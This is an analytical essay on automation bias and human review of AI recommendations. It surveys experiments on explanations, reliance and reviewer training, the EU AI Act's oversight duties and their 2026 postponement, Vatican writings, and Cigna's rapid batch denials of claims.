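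The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The researchers therefore ended the test with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure had enough information to work out why. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they stayed closer to the wrong price than participants who were not shown how the model calculated prices. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the test with 750 other people and scaled prices down to typical American levels.

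The participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but this understanding did not make them follow it more closely when it was right or help them correct it when it was wrong. The model could also make people's estimates worse, whether or not they saw its workings. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model estimated the price more accurately than people who had one.

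Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload: people busy with the formula overlooked the unusual apartments. Two of their results support this. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than those shown the workings in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note on the screen pointed out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared. Apparently people had not paid enough attention to the case in front of them. An official who used the same formula for years might learn its weaknesses better than someone pricing a dozen apartments for a small fee, but the experiments give little support to the idea that publishing the formula is enough.

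### Reasons that persuade

Most people who ask a system to explain itself want reasons for a single result. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in the studies that seemed to show the value of such explanations. In one of those studies, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, including an explanation that doesn't improve their judgment. The organisation would get even better results by using the AI alone.

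Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, some to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, others to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. After screening out careless participants, they had about 100 people in each version of each task. Everyone except the group that worked unaided saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation, either highlights on the most influential words in a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

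On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score did better than either, at 89%. With an explanation added, they reached 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if they simply made the AI more persuasive. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, so participants learned to rely on the AI less.

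The way the researchers prepared the logic questions helps to explain why good reasons can mislead. The study guide they used justified only the correct answers, so one researcher wrote an argument for every wrong answer, in the same tone and at the same length. A reviewer learns little from a well-argued recommendation if a competent writer could have argued equally well for the opposite.

The same experiment tested something close to Benanti's idea of a machine that signals its own uncertainty. When the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, the screen also showed the strongest evidence for the alternative answer. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its errors, since seven of its eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews fell in the less confident half. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone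 who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer, and the highlighted words may not have helped with that.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered a reason for such disappointing results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether to accept a recommendation or check it by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. In most earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation did not change the choice.

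The researchers tested this in five studies, in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named the right one 80% of the time. When the researchers added an explanation, it was usually a highlighted path to the exit the AI had chosen. If that exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance. Finding the way through a large maze is tedious, but following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is fairly easy. The researchers then replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". These contained the same information, but people who read them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who had no explanation.

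The researchers also made the error as obvious as they could by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people do not follow a machine when they can see at a glance that it is wrong. In another study, overreliance fell when the researchers raised the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents, which supports the idea that people weigh effort against gain.

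This condition is demanding. Suppose a reviewer thinks that one recommendation in ten is wrong and would spend 20 minutes to catch an error. Since the reviewer does not know which recommendations are wrong, checking each one is worth up to two minutes. The reviewer will skip a proper check that takes ten minutes but will do it if an explanation cuts it to one minute. If the system improves until only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, a check is worth only 12 seconds, and the reviewer will skip even the one-minute check. This reasoning suggests that a better system needs explanations that are quicker to verify, and it fits the evidence that people check reliable machines less.

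Two features of the mazes made errors easier to catch from the explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues paired every wrong exit with an impossible path, so the explanation always revealed the error, which no one can guarantee in a real system. Anyone can also check the answer to a maze immediately, whereas an explanation of a forecast can make its inputs easy to check while leaving the forecast as uncertain as before. A judge who reads that a defendant has a high risk of reoffending can check the past convictions behind the score, but not whether the defendant will offend again.

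### Sources, and arguments on both sides

Language models produce explanations without being asked, and these are fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, whose answers the researchers had collected in advance from ChatGPT and Perplexity. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

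Explanations led people to rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as the highlighted words did in the review experiment. Sources also increased reliance on correct answers, though by less, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but this result is based on only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers.

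A source gives the reader something outside the answer to compare it with, as a payslip does for the benefits official. But this helps only if the source is real and relevant, and if someone opens it. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that AI search engines often attach inaccurate sources, a case study in which ChatGPT made sources up, and an earlier experiment whose participants rarely clicked on the links. Participants in their own study felt more confident when they saw sources, explanations or both, so an official could feel reassured by links without reading any of them.

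In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose problems that participants could not check for themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. They judged whether an AI's answer to each problem was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, and each group saw different material with the answers.

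One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text that some models generate before answering. Other groups saw a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it. The table includes the catch rate, which follows from the published accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
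|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 47% | 47% |
| Argument in favour | 75% | 42% | 44% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 41% |

An argument in favour made people accept many more correct answers and somewhat more wrong ones. People shown arguments on both sides had the highest catch rate, as one would hope when a reviewer hears the case against a recommendation. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and chance would often produce a seven-point difference between groups of that size. In the much larger experiment with beer and book reviews, showing evidence for both answers brought no significant improvement over showing the confidence score.

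The last column shows what the researchers call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, but by their figures it was highest among people who saw no explanation, which they attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. False trust matters to a manager deciding how far to rely on approved files, but a claimant whose file contains an error depends on the catch rate, and for her the one-sided argument was probably no help and possibly slightly harmful.

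These experiments fix the proportion of wrong answers in advance, so they measure how people respond to errors, not how often current models make them. Other kinds of warning have also had mixed results. According to the literature review in *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of software that links an AI's claims to passages in research papers, highlighting confidence helped people catch errors in one recent laboratory study. In another, marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but often took people longer and did not reliably help them accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

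### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the result. The apartment formula was faithful because the amounts on the screen were the model. The highlighted words in the review experiment were an approximation that a separate program calculated after the AI had made its prediction. A language model's explanation of its own answer is not guaranteed to match what produced the answer, even approximately. Kim and colleagues make this explicit by defining an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, which need not be why the model gave it.

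Palod and colleagues warn against reading a model's reasoning trace as a record of its computation, even though the trace comes before the answer and so looks like a better candidate for an explanation. They cite experiments in which models produced correct answers after traces that made no sense to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the trace itself, which puts users a step further from the computation. Participants in their study seem to have sensed some of this, since they rated traces and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer.

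Some researchers have instead measured whether an explanation supports the answer that comes with it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to flawed chains of reasoning, cites work from 2024 that found a large portion of language-model explanations did not adequately support their answers. This is a different defect from misrepresenting how the model reached its answer, which an explanation can do even when it supports that answer perfectly.

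Readers have difficulty noticing unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time rated answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones. This creates a problem for the Rome Call's two wordings. A company could make an opaque system "understandable to all" by having a language model write a clear paragraph about each decision, and few readers would know whether the paragraph was true. This would be cheaper than building a system whose workings people could follow.

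An unfaithful explanation does not always matter to the reviewer. Someone who can check a mathematical proof line by line does not need to know whether the model found it that way, and a payslip proves the income whatever the software did with it. Faithfulness matters when the reviewer needs to know whether the system used a ground that it should not have used. Suppose a lender's software marks down applicants from a certain district and then gives "insufficient income" as the reason. The reviewer confirms that the income is low and signs, approving a discriminatory decision even though every fact in the explanation is correct. The transparency that the dicasteries want for reducing bias therefore requires faithful explanations. An auditor who compares the outcomes of many applications is more likely to find the problem than a reviewer who reads one explanation at a time.

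### What an explanation has to do

An explanation counters automation bias when it makes a wrong recommendation easier to discover. To do that, it must look different when the recommendation is wrong, as the path through the wall did, and the reviewer must be able to see the difference quickly. Fluent reasons usually read much the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong. The apartment formula contained the clue, but reviewers could not see it quickly.

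The reviewer also needs evidence from a different source than the mistake. If an employer misreports a claimant's earnings, an explanation that displays the report will confirm the error, while the claimant's payslip would expose it. Suppose that of 100 wrong recommendations, 60 contradict documents in the file, 25 rest on false documents, and 15 are forecasts that nobody can check in advance. Even a reviewer who used well-chosen evidence perfectly would catch at most 60. That would still be four times as many as the complacent reviewer in the earlier example, and the improvement would come from better screens and files, with no change in the reviewer's character.

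An organisation can test whether its explanations meet this standard by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and comparing how often reviewers catch them with and without the explanations. Asking reviewers whether the explanations are useful is not a substitute. In the apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the model whose workings they could see, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely and were worse at correcting its mistakes.

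### People who need reasons but review nothing

Most people who want an explanation will never approve or reject a system's recommendations, so it matters little to them that explanations fail to help reviewers catch more errors. A woman who loses her housing benefit wants to know why, partly so that she can do something about it and partly because an office that can stop her rent money owes her a reason. The office owes her that reason even if the decision is correct and she doesn't intend to challenge it. Laws that give people a right to reasons protect both interests.

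She may also be better than the official at checking the decision. She knows what she earned in March, so if the letter states the income the office used, she can spot a mistake in seconds, without the effort that discourages a reviewer with hundreds of files. The letter comes after the official has signed, so it doesn't help reviewers catch more errors, but it can begin a correction.

Simple models also help people in her position. The participants who saw the two-feature apartment formula were the best at predicting what it would do, and that skill would help an applicant work out whether an extra day's work each week would make her lose the benefit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues remark that a regulator, an engineer and a manager may each need a different kind of explanation. A simple formula may help the applicant and the regulator even if it does little for the reviewer, which is a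 reason to prefer it to an opaque system of similar accuracy.

The dicasteries also worry, in paragraph 44, that when nobody understands how a system reached a harmful result, it becomes difficult to determine who is responsible. A record of the data, settings and software version behind each decision would help an investigator establish responsibility, even if neither the official nor the claimant could understand it.

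All of these people depend on faithful explanations more than the reviewer does. The lender's software marked the applicant down for her district, but the explanation she read was that her income was insufficient. She might work more hours and apply again, only to be marked down for the same undisclosed reason.

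## Requiring decision-makers to understand the system

Explanations reach reviewers with particular cases, but training has to come earlier. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes about informed users (paragraph 106) and learning when not to use AI (paragraph 140). As a rule for institutions, this would mean that people must know a system's purpose, limits and typical errors before using it to make decisions.

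The rule does not require full understanding. Doctors can responsibly prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because they know what each drug treats, which patients it endangers and which side effects to watch for. An official can know comparable things about software that even its designers only partly understand, so the rule suits opaque systems better than a demand for transparency does.

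"Understanding the system" is still vague, because it covers abilities that people can have separately. An official who has to sign a recommendation to stop a woman's housing benefit may have general knowledge of AI, for instance that software can report high confidence in a wrong answer and that people tend to trust it too much. He may know where this program fails, such as when it misreads the income of seasonal workers. Or he may be able to work out her entitlement from the file without software. An official with 20 years' service may have only this last skill, while a recruit fresh from an AI course may have only the general knowledge.

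### The European Union's version

The closest legal equivalent is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Many of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, including many that employers, police forces and welfare offices use.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (full text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Reviewers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override the output, stop the system or decide not to use it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output (automation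 bias). Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These two articles cover most of what the religious proposal would require, and the freedom not to use the system is a fair legal counterpart to Leo XIV's paragraph 140. But awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since many students in the prescribing experiment followed wrong alerts despite a warning. Providers need only make awareness possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *Human Oversight*, a commentary on the proposed Act, objected that the draft gave no clear standard of meaningful oversight and risked "rubber stamping" compliance without certainty that the oversight worked. Much of that criticism still applies to the enacted article.

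The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer independently catches 15% of them. One reviewer would let 85 through and two would let 72 through. If each caught 60%, one would let 40 through and two would let 16 through. A second reviewer therefore helps much more when both are good at the task, and helps less than these figures suggest when both make the same mistakes. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

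### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act before most of these duties had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed Articles 14(4) and 26(2) without changing their wording.

| Duty | Who has it | Change to the duty | Date of application |
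|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers of all AI systems | Weaker wording | February 2025, with the new wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14: systems that people can oversee | Providers of high-risk systems | Same wording, but the Commission may limit it for some products | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits (was 2 August 2026), and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (was 2 August 2027) |
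| Article 26(2): competent reviewers | Deployers of high-risk systems | None | The same dates as Article 14 |

The legislators said they were easing the burden on companies because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The European Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to when such arrangements were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

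The amending regulation changed Article 4 less than its recital suggests. The old text required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy, so it already allowed for failure, though the recital describes it as an obligation to "ensure" literacy. The new text requires measures "to support the development" of literacy, and adds that nobody has to guarantee a particular level for any individual. A&O Shearman calls this an obligation of means, a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. The most important loss is the word "sufficient", because an inspector could have asked an employer what level was sufficient for the work.

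There is a reasonable case for the change, because Article 4 applies to a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot as well as to a court that consults risk scores, and a strict duty would be excessive for the bakery. The court would have to meet the stricter standard of Article 26(2) in any case, but that standard does not apply until December 2027. This delay seems to matter more than the new wording, because until then, under these three articles, a welfare office has only the weaker duty towards the officials who review its software's recommendations.

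Two less conspicuous amendments also affect reviewers. One requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where it will limit certain requirements, possibly including Article 14, for AI in regulated products. It may do this only where the law on the product gives equal or better protection, and it cannot limit Article 26. The other amendment applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must now tell that company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Reviewers need exactly this information, but the amendment only requires the provider to give it to the other company.

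### Twenty hours of training

The Act's definition of AI literacy covers the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested how doctors deal with bad advice. AI literacy training was a condition of entry. The 44 doctors who took part had completed 20 hours of it, covering what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

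Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive recommendations without errors and 22 to receive recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six patients. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

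The doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those with faulty ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those patients, its preferred diagnosis was correct in about 62% of cases involving the other three.

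The doctors could choose whether to use ChatGPT, so the trial also bears on Leo XIV's idea of learning when not to use AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted it, including most of those in each group. Being free to ignore the system, even after a course in critical evaluation, did not protect the doctors enough.

The trial does not show that the training was useless, because all the doctors had taken the course and untrained doctors might have accepted more errors. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. The prescribing experiment did include scenarios without software, and the students did worse with misleading alerts than with none.

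Other evidence about general instruction is thin and not encouraging. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with a chatbot, and notes that research on automation bias at that stage of training is limited. Johannes Walter, writing in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even though they received an explanation of how it worked and interacted with it over several rounds.

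One reason may be that general knowledge applies equally to every file. An official who knows that the software is wrong one time in ten does not know which recommendations are wrong. If he became more suspicious and overturned one in ten recommendations at random, then out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, he would on average correct 10 errors and introduce 90, leaving 180 errors instead of 100. Suspicion helps only if he can tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

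### People who can do the task themselves

A skilled reviewer can compare the recommendation with their own judgment. Two studies of medical images compared readers with different amounts of experience, which is a rough measure of skill. One is the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, for which *Augmentation or erosion?* also gives the results of moderately experienced radiologists. The other, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms.

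| Experience of the readers | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right suggestion and with a wrong one | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

The false alarms strongly affected inexperienced readers of the brain scans but did not change the proportion of scans that very experienced readers called unremarkable. With the mammograms, experience gave only partial protection. The difference between the two studies may be partly due to chance, because each percentage for the brain scans rests on only 30 readings. The tasks also differed, since an AI mark on a scan shows an expert where to look, while a suggested category for a whole mammogram leaves the expert more to search.

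In the mammogram study, the three groups performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were right, scoring between 80% and 82%. A hospital that judged its radiologists by their results on ordinary days with a good system would see little reason to prefer the experienced ones until the system failed.

Years of experience are not quite the same as skill. Senior radiologists may also be more confident, or less worried about having to defend a disagreement with a machine. The apartment experiments provide some evidence that skill itself, or at least exercising it, helps, since people who priced every apartment before seeing the model's workings corrected its mistakes better than those who did not.

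If skill protects reviewers, the way organisations introduce these systems is a problem. They often buy software so that fewer or less skilled people can do the work, and an official who only approves recommendations gets little practice in calculating entitlements. An office could counter this by having officials decide some files, say one in twenty, before they see the software's recommendation. That would take time, but it would give Leo XIV's advice about when not to use AI a practical meaning, since officials would sometimes work without the software, however good it was, to remain able to judge it.

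### Knowing where this system fails

A reviewer who knows where a system tends to make mistakes can examine those cases more carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the experiment that comes closest to testing this. In this randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

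Doctors in the control group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, but the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. Both groups had received AI training, so this benefit was in addition to any from the training.

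The trial cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a doctor cannot tell from an average accuracy which of the six recommendations to doubt. The AI Act would mostly provide the benchmark figure. Article 15 requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it does not require them to give the reviewer a rating for each case.

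The ratings averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. This avoids one weakness of Benanti's machine that reports its own doubt, which would have to detect its own errors even when it was confident. But the researchers had planted the errors, and three other models may detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they would all have made. If the models share a gap in their training data, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor would probably trust that diagnosis more than one with no light.

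People can also learn a system's weaknesses in advance. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, suppose that 40 of the errors are in the 60 files on seasonal workers. An official who knows this reads those 60 files as carefully as the alert reviewer and corrects 60% of their errors, or 24. He remains complacent about the rest and corrects 15% of the other 60 errors, or nine. He catches 33 errors instead of 15 while reading only 6% of the files carefully.

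He may become more careless with the rest because he thinks he knows where the errors are. Even if his catch rate there fell to 5%, he would still catch 27 errors overall, so the knowledge is worth having in this example. Its value depends on how concentrated the errors are. If seasonal workers accounted for only six of the 100 errors, the same careful reading would hardly change the total. The list of weaknesses also has to be kept current, because an update may fix one and create another. Even a current list can include only the failures that someone has already discovered.

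Of the three kinds of competence, general knowledge of AI has the weakest evidence as a protection against wrong recommendations, although a reviewer may need some to understand a system's known failures. Skill at the task has better support but takes years to acquire. Knowledge of where a system fails is quicker to acquire and looks promising if the reviewer receives it with the file, but the only direct evidence is one modest trial, in which a rating replaced the doctor's own knowledge of the system. An employer with time for only one more day of training would probably do better to spend it on the last 50 mistakes made by the office's own software than on a general course about AI.

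### Testing oversight before relying on it

The employer could also test whether the training worked. Walter proposed such testing for the whole of the AI Act while it was still a draft. He criticised the draft for presupposing systems whose design allowed effective oversight. He wanted the law to acknowledge that oversight may sometimes be impossible, and to require randomised controlled trials as part of the conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. He argued that nobody should introduce a system in its current form if it had biases that oversight could not prevent.

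His opening example shows that competence is not always the problem. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die this way. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted the operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. That was too late for any driver to respond, however well she understood the car. Training on the car's limitations might have kept the operator watching the road, but it could not have made the alert come earlier.

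Researchers could run the kind of trial Walter wants by planting wrong recommendations, as in the test of explanations suggested earlier. They would randomly assign reviewers to different forms of oversight, such as a general course or a list of known failures, or to a group that worked without the system, and then compare the errors that remained. Comparing reviewers with this last group would show whether those who miss the system's errors would have avoided them on their own.

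Oversight is harder to test realistically when the system is more accurate, because wrong recommendations are rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 15% to 30% in the share of errors reviewers catch, researchers would need about 120 wrong recommendations in each group, and more if reviewers differ a lot from one another. Each group would have to review about 1,200 files if one recommendation in ten is wrong, and about 12,000 if one in a hundred is. Researchers can reduce these numbers by planting extra errors, but reviewers who meet errors often are likely to become more alert than they would be at work.

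Small organisations could not pay for such trials, although providers might run them once for many customers. Some decisions have no correct answer to check against. For example, nobody learns whether a defendant whom the judge kept in prison would have offended again. A trial would also count a judge's mercy as an error. Trials before the launch test reviewers who have not yet had the months of good experience with the system that make people stop checking. Walter's proposal would therefore work better with further tests after the launch, using a few planted errors at unpredictable times.

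These objections concern the cost and precision of a test, but an organisation that does not test its reviewers has even less information. The Act's requirement of "effective" oversight would mean more if someone measured the effect of that oversight. Article 14 does not require such a measurement, but it does not prevent a provider or regulator from making one before December 2027.

The test should match the conditions of the job. The doctors in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes for each patient. If benefits officials had the same time in a trial but only three minutes per file at work, the trial would probably overstate how many errors they catch.

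## Manageable caseloads and time to decide

An official who has three minutes per file may not have time to open the payslips, however well trained. Religious writers have discussed pace mostly in connection with war and working conditions, so anyone who wants a caseload rule for reviewers has to derive it from those writings.

### Pace in the religious texts

The most relevant passage is paragraph 199 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo XIV writes about war and the moral timeframe for judgment. Software can select a target much faster than a person can weigh whether to attack it, so a commander who keeps up with the software may have no time to judge. Applying this argument to a welfare office extends it beyond war, but in one respect it is stronger there, because no enemy forces the office to decide 240 claims a day, whereas an army can argue that it has to match the speed of the enemy's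 machines. On the other hand, an office can usually reverse a wrong refusal, while a death is permanent.

Paragraph 106 favours slower adoption of AI, but slow adoption does not guarantee that staff have enough time to decide each case. An office could spend three years introducing a system carefully and then give its reviewers two seconds per file.

In paragraph 150, Leo XIV quotes paragraph 67 of the Vatican's 2025 note, where the dicasteries complain that AI "frequently forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines". They add that it can deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks. Their concern here is for workers, and a claimant would benefit only indirectly from a more humane pace. Paragraph 74 of the note deals more directly with the people affected by decisions, since the dicasteries expect health professionals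 to use all their skill and intelligence in choices about patients.

Neither these paragraphs nor the Rome Call sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer. The caseload rule is therefore an inference, though a straightforward one, since an employer who requires a person to judge must also give that person enough time to do so.

The EDPS, a secular body, does explicitly ask organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review". It gives no figure either, with good reason. An operator can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a driving offence. A single time limit would be too generous for the first task or too strict for the second.

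### What twenty minutes costs

In an eight-hour working day, a reviewer with 240 files has two minutes for each, and one with 24 files has 20 minutes. The table shows how much work the software saves on 1,000 claims, assuming an official needs 30 minutes to decide each claim without it.

| Minutes per file | Files per day | Working days for 1,000 files | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, without software | 16 | 62.5 | None |
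| 20 | 24 | 41.7 | 33% |
| 2 | 240 | 4.2 | 93% |

The office saves 58 working days per 1,000 claims if reviewers spend two minutes on each claim, and 21 if they spend 20 minutes. If the software costs more than 21 days' wages per 1,000 claims, an office that allows 20 minutes would be better off without it. This is probably the main reason organisations do not adopt manageable caseloads on their own initiative, since they justified buying the software by the time it would save, and careful review uses up most of that time.

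Suppose, optimistically, that increasing review time from two minutes to 20 per case turns the complacent reviewer of the first example, who corrects 15 of 100 wrong recommendations, into the alert one, who corrects 60. The office spends 18,000 more minutes and corrects 45 more errors, or nearly seven hours per correction. The alert reviewer also overturns more good recommendations, so the total number of errors falls by only 20, and each error avoided takes 15 hours. Spending that much of an official's time is reasonable to prevent a family's eviction, but not to prevent a wrong decision about a parking permit. If only ten recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, each additional correction would take more than eight working days.

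An office can reduce the time spent on review by concentrating it on the decisions that hurt people. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations are refusals, reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each refusal and two minutes on each approval. This would take 11.7 working days and save 81% of the original time. Wrong approvals would get less attention, and the public would pay for them. Still, this division fits a line on health care that the dicasteries quote in paragraph 75 of their note, which describes a good use of resources as one that avoids "penalizing the most fragile".

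Slow review also harms people. If 240 claims arrive each working day and the only reviewer decides 24, then after 20 working days 4,320 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 180 more working days even if no further claims arrive. Limiting caseloads without adding staff therefore spares some people wrong decisions by leaving others waiting for one.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign denials so quickly that they had little room for judgment, according to a March 2023 report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of illnesses for which the company accepts the test or treatment. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, a company doctor who reviews claims, with denial as the proposed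 outcome.

Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One said it took ten seconds to submit 50. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, so two or three doctors could have signed them all in a week. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months, and at 20 minutes each, about 300 doctors. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At two minutes each, those claims would have filled 504 eight-hour days.

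Cigna's own estimates suggest why it did not hire those doctors. A traditional denial, processed by a nurse and then a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Traditional review would have cost more than that, so the saving would have depended on doctors spending almost no time on each claim.

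Under a strict caseload limit, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying for the test, and nobody would have reviewed those claims. Patients would have been better off in the short run. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, defends it by arguing that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care, and that requiring doctors to review each rejection by hand would add administrative expense.

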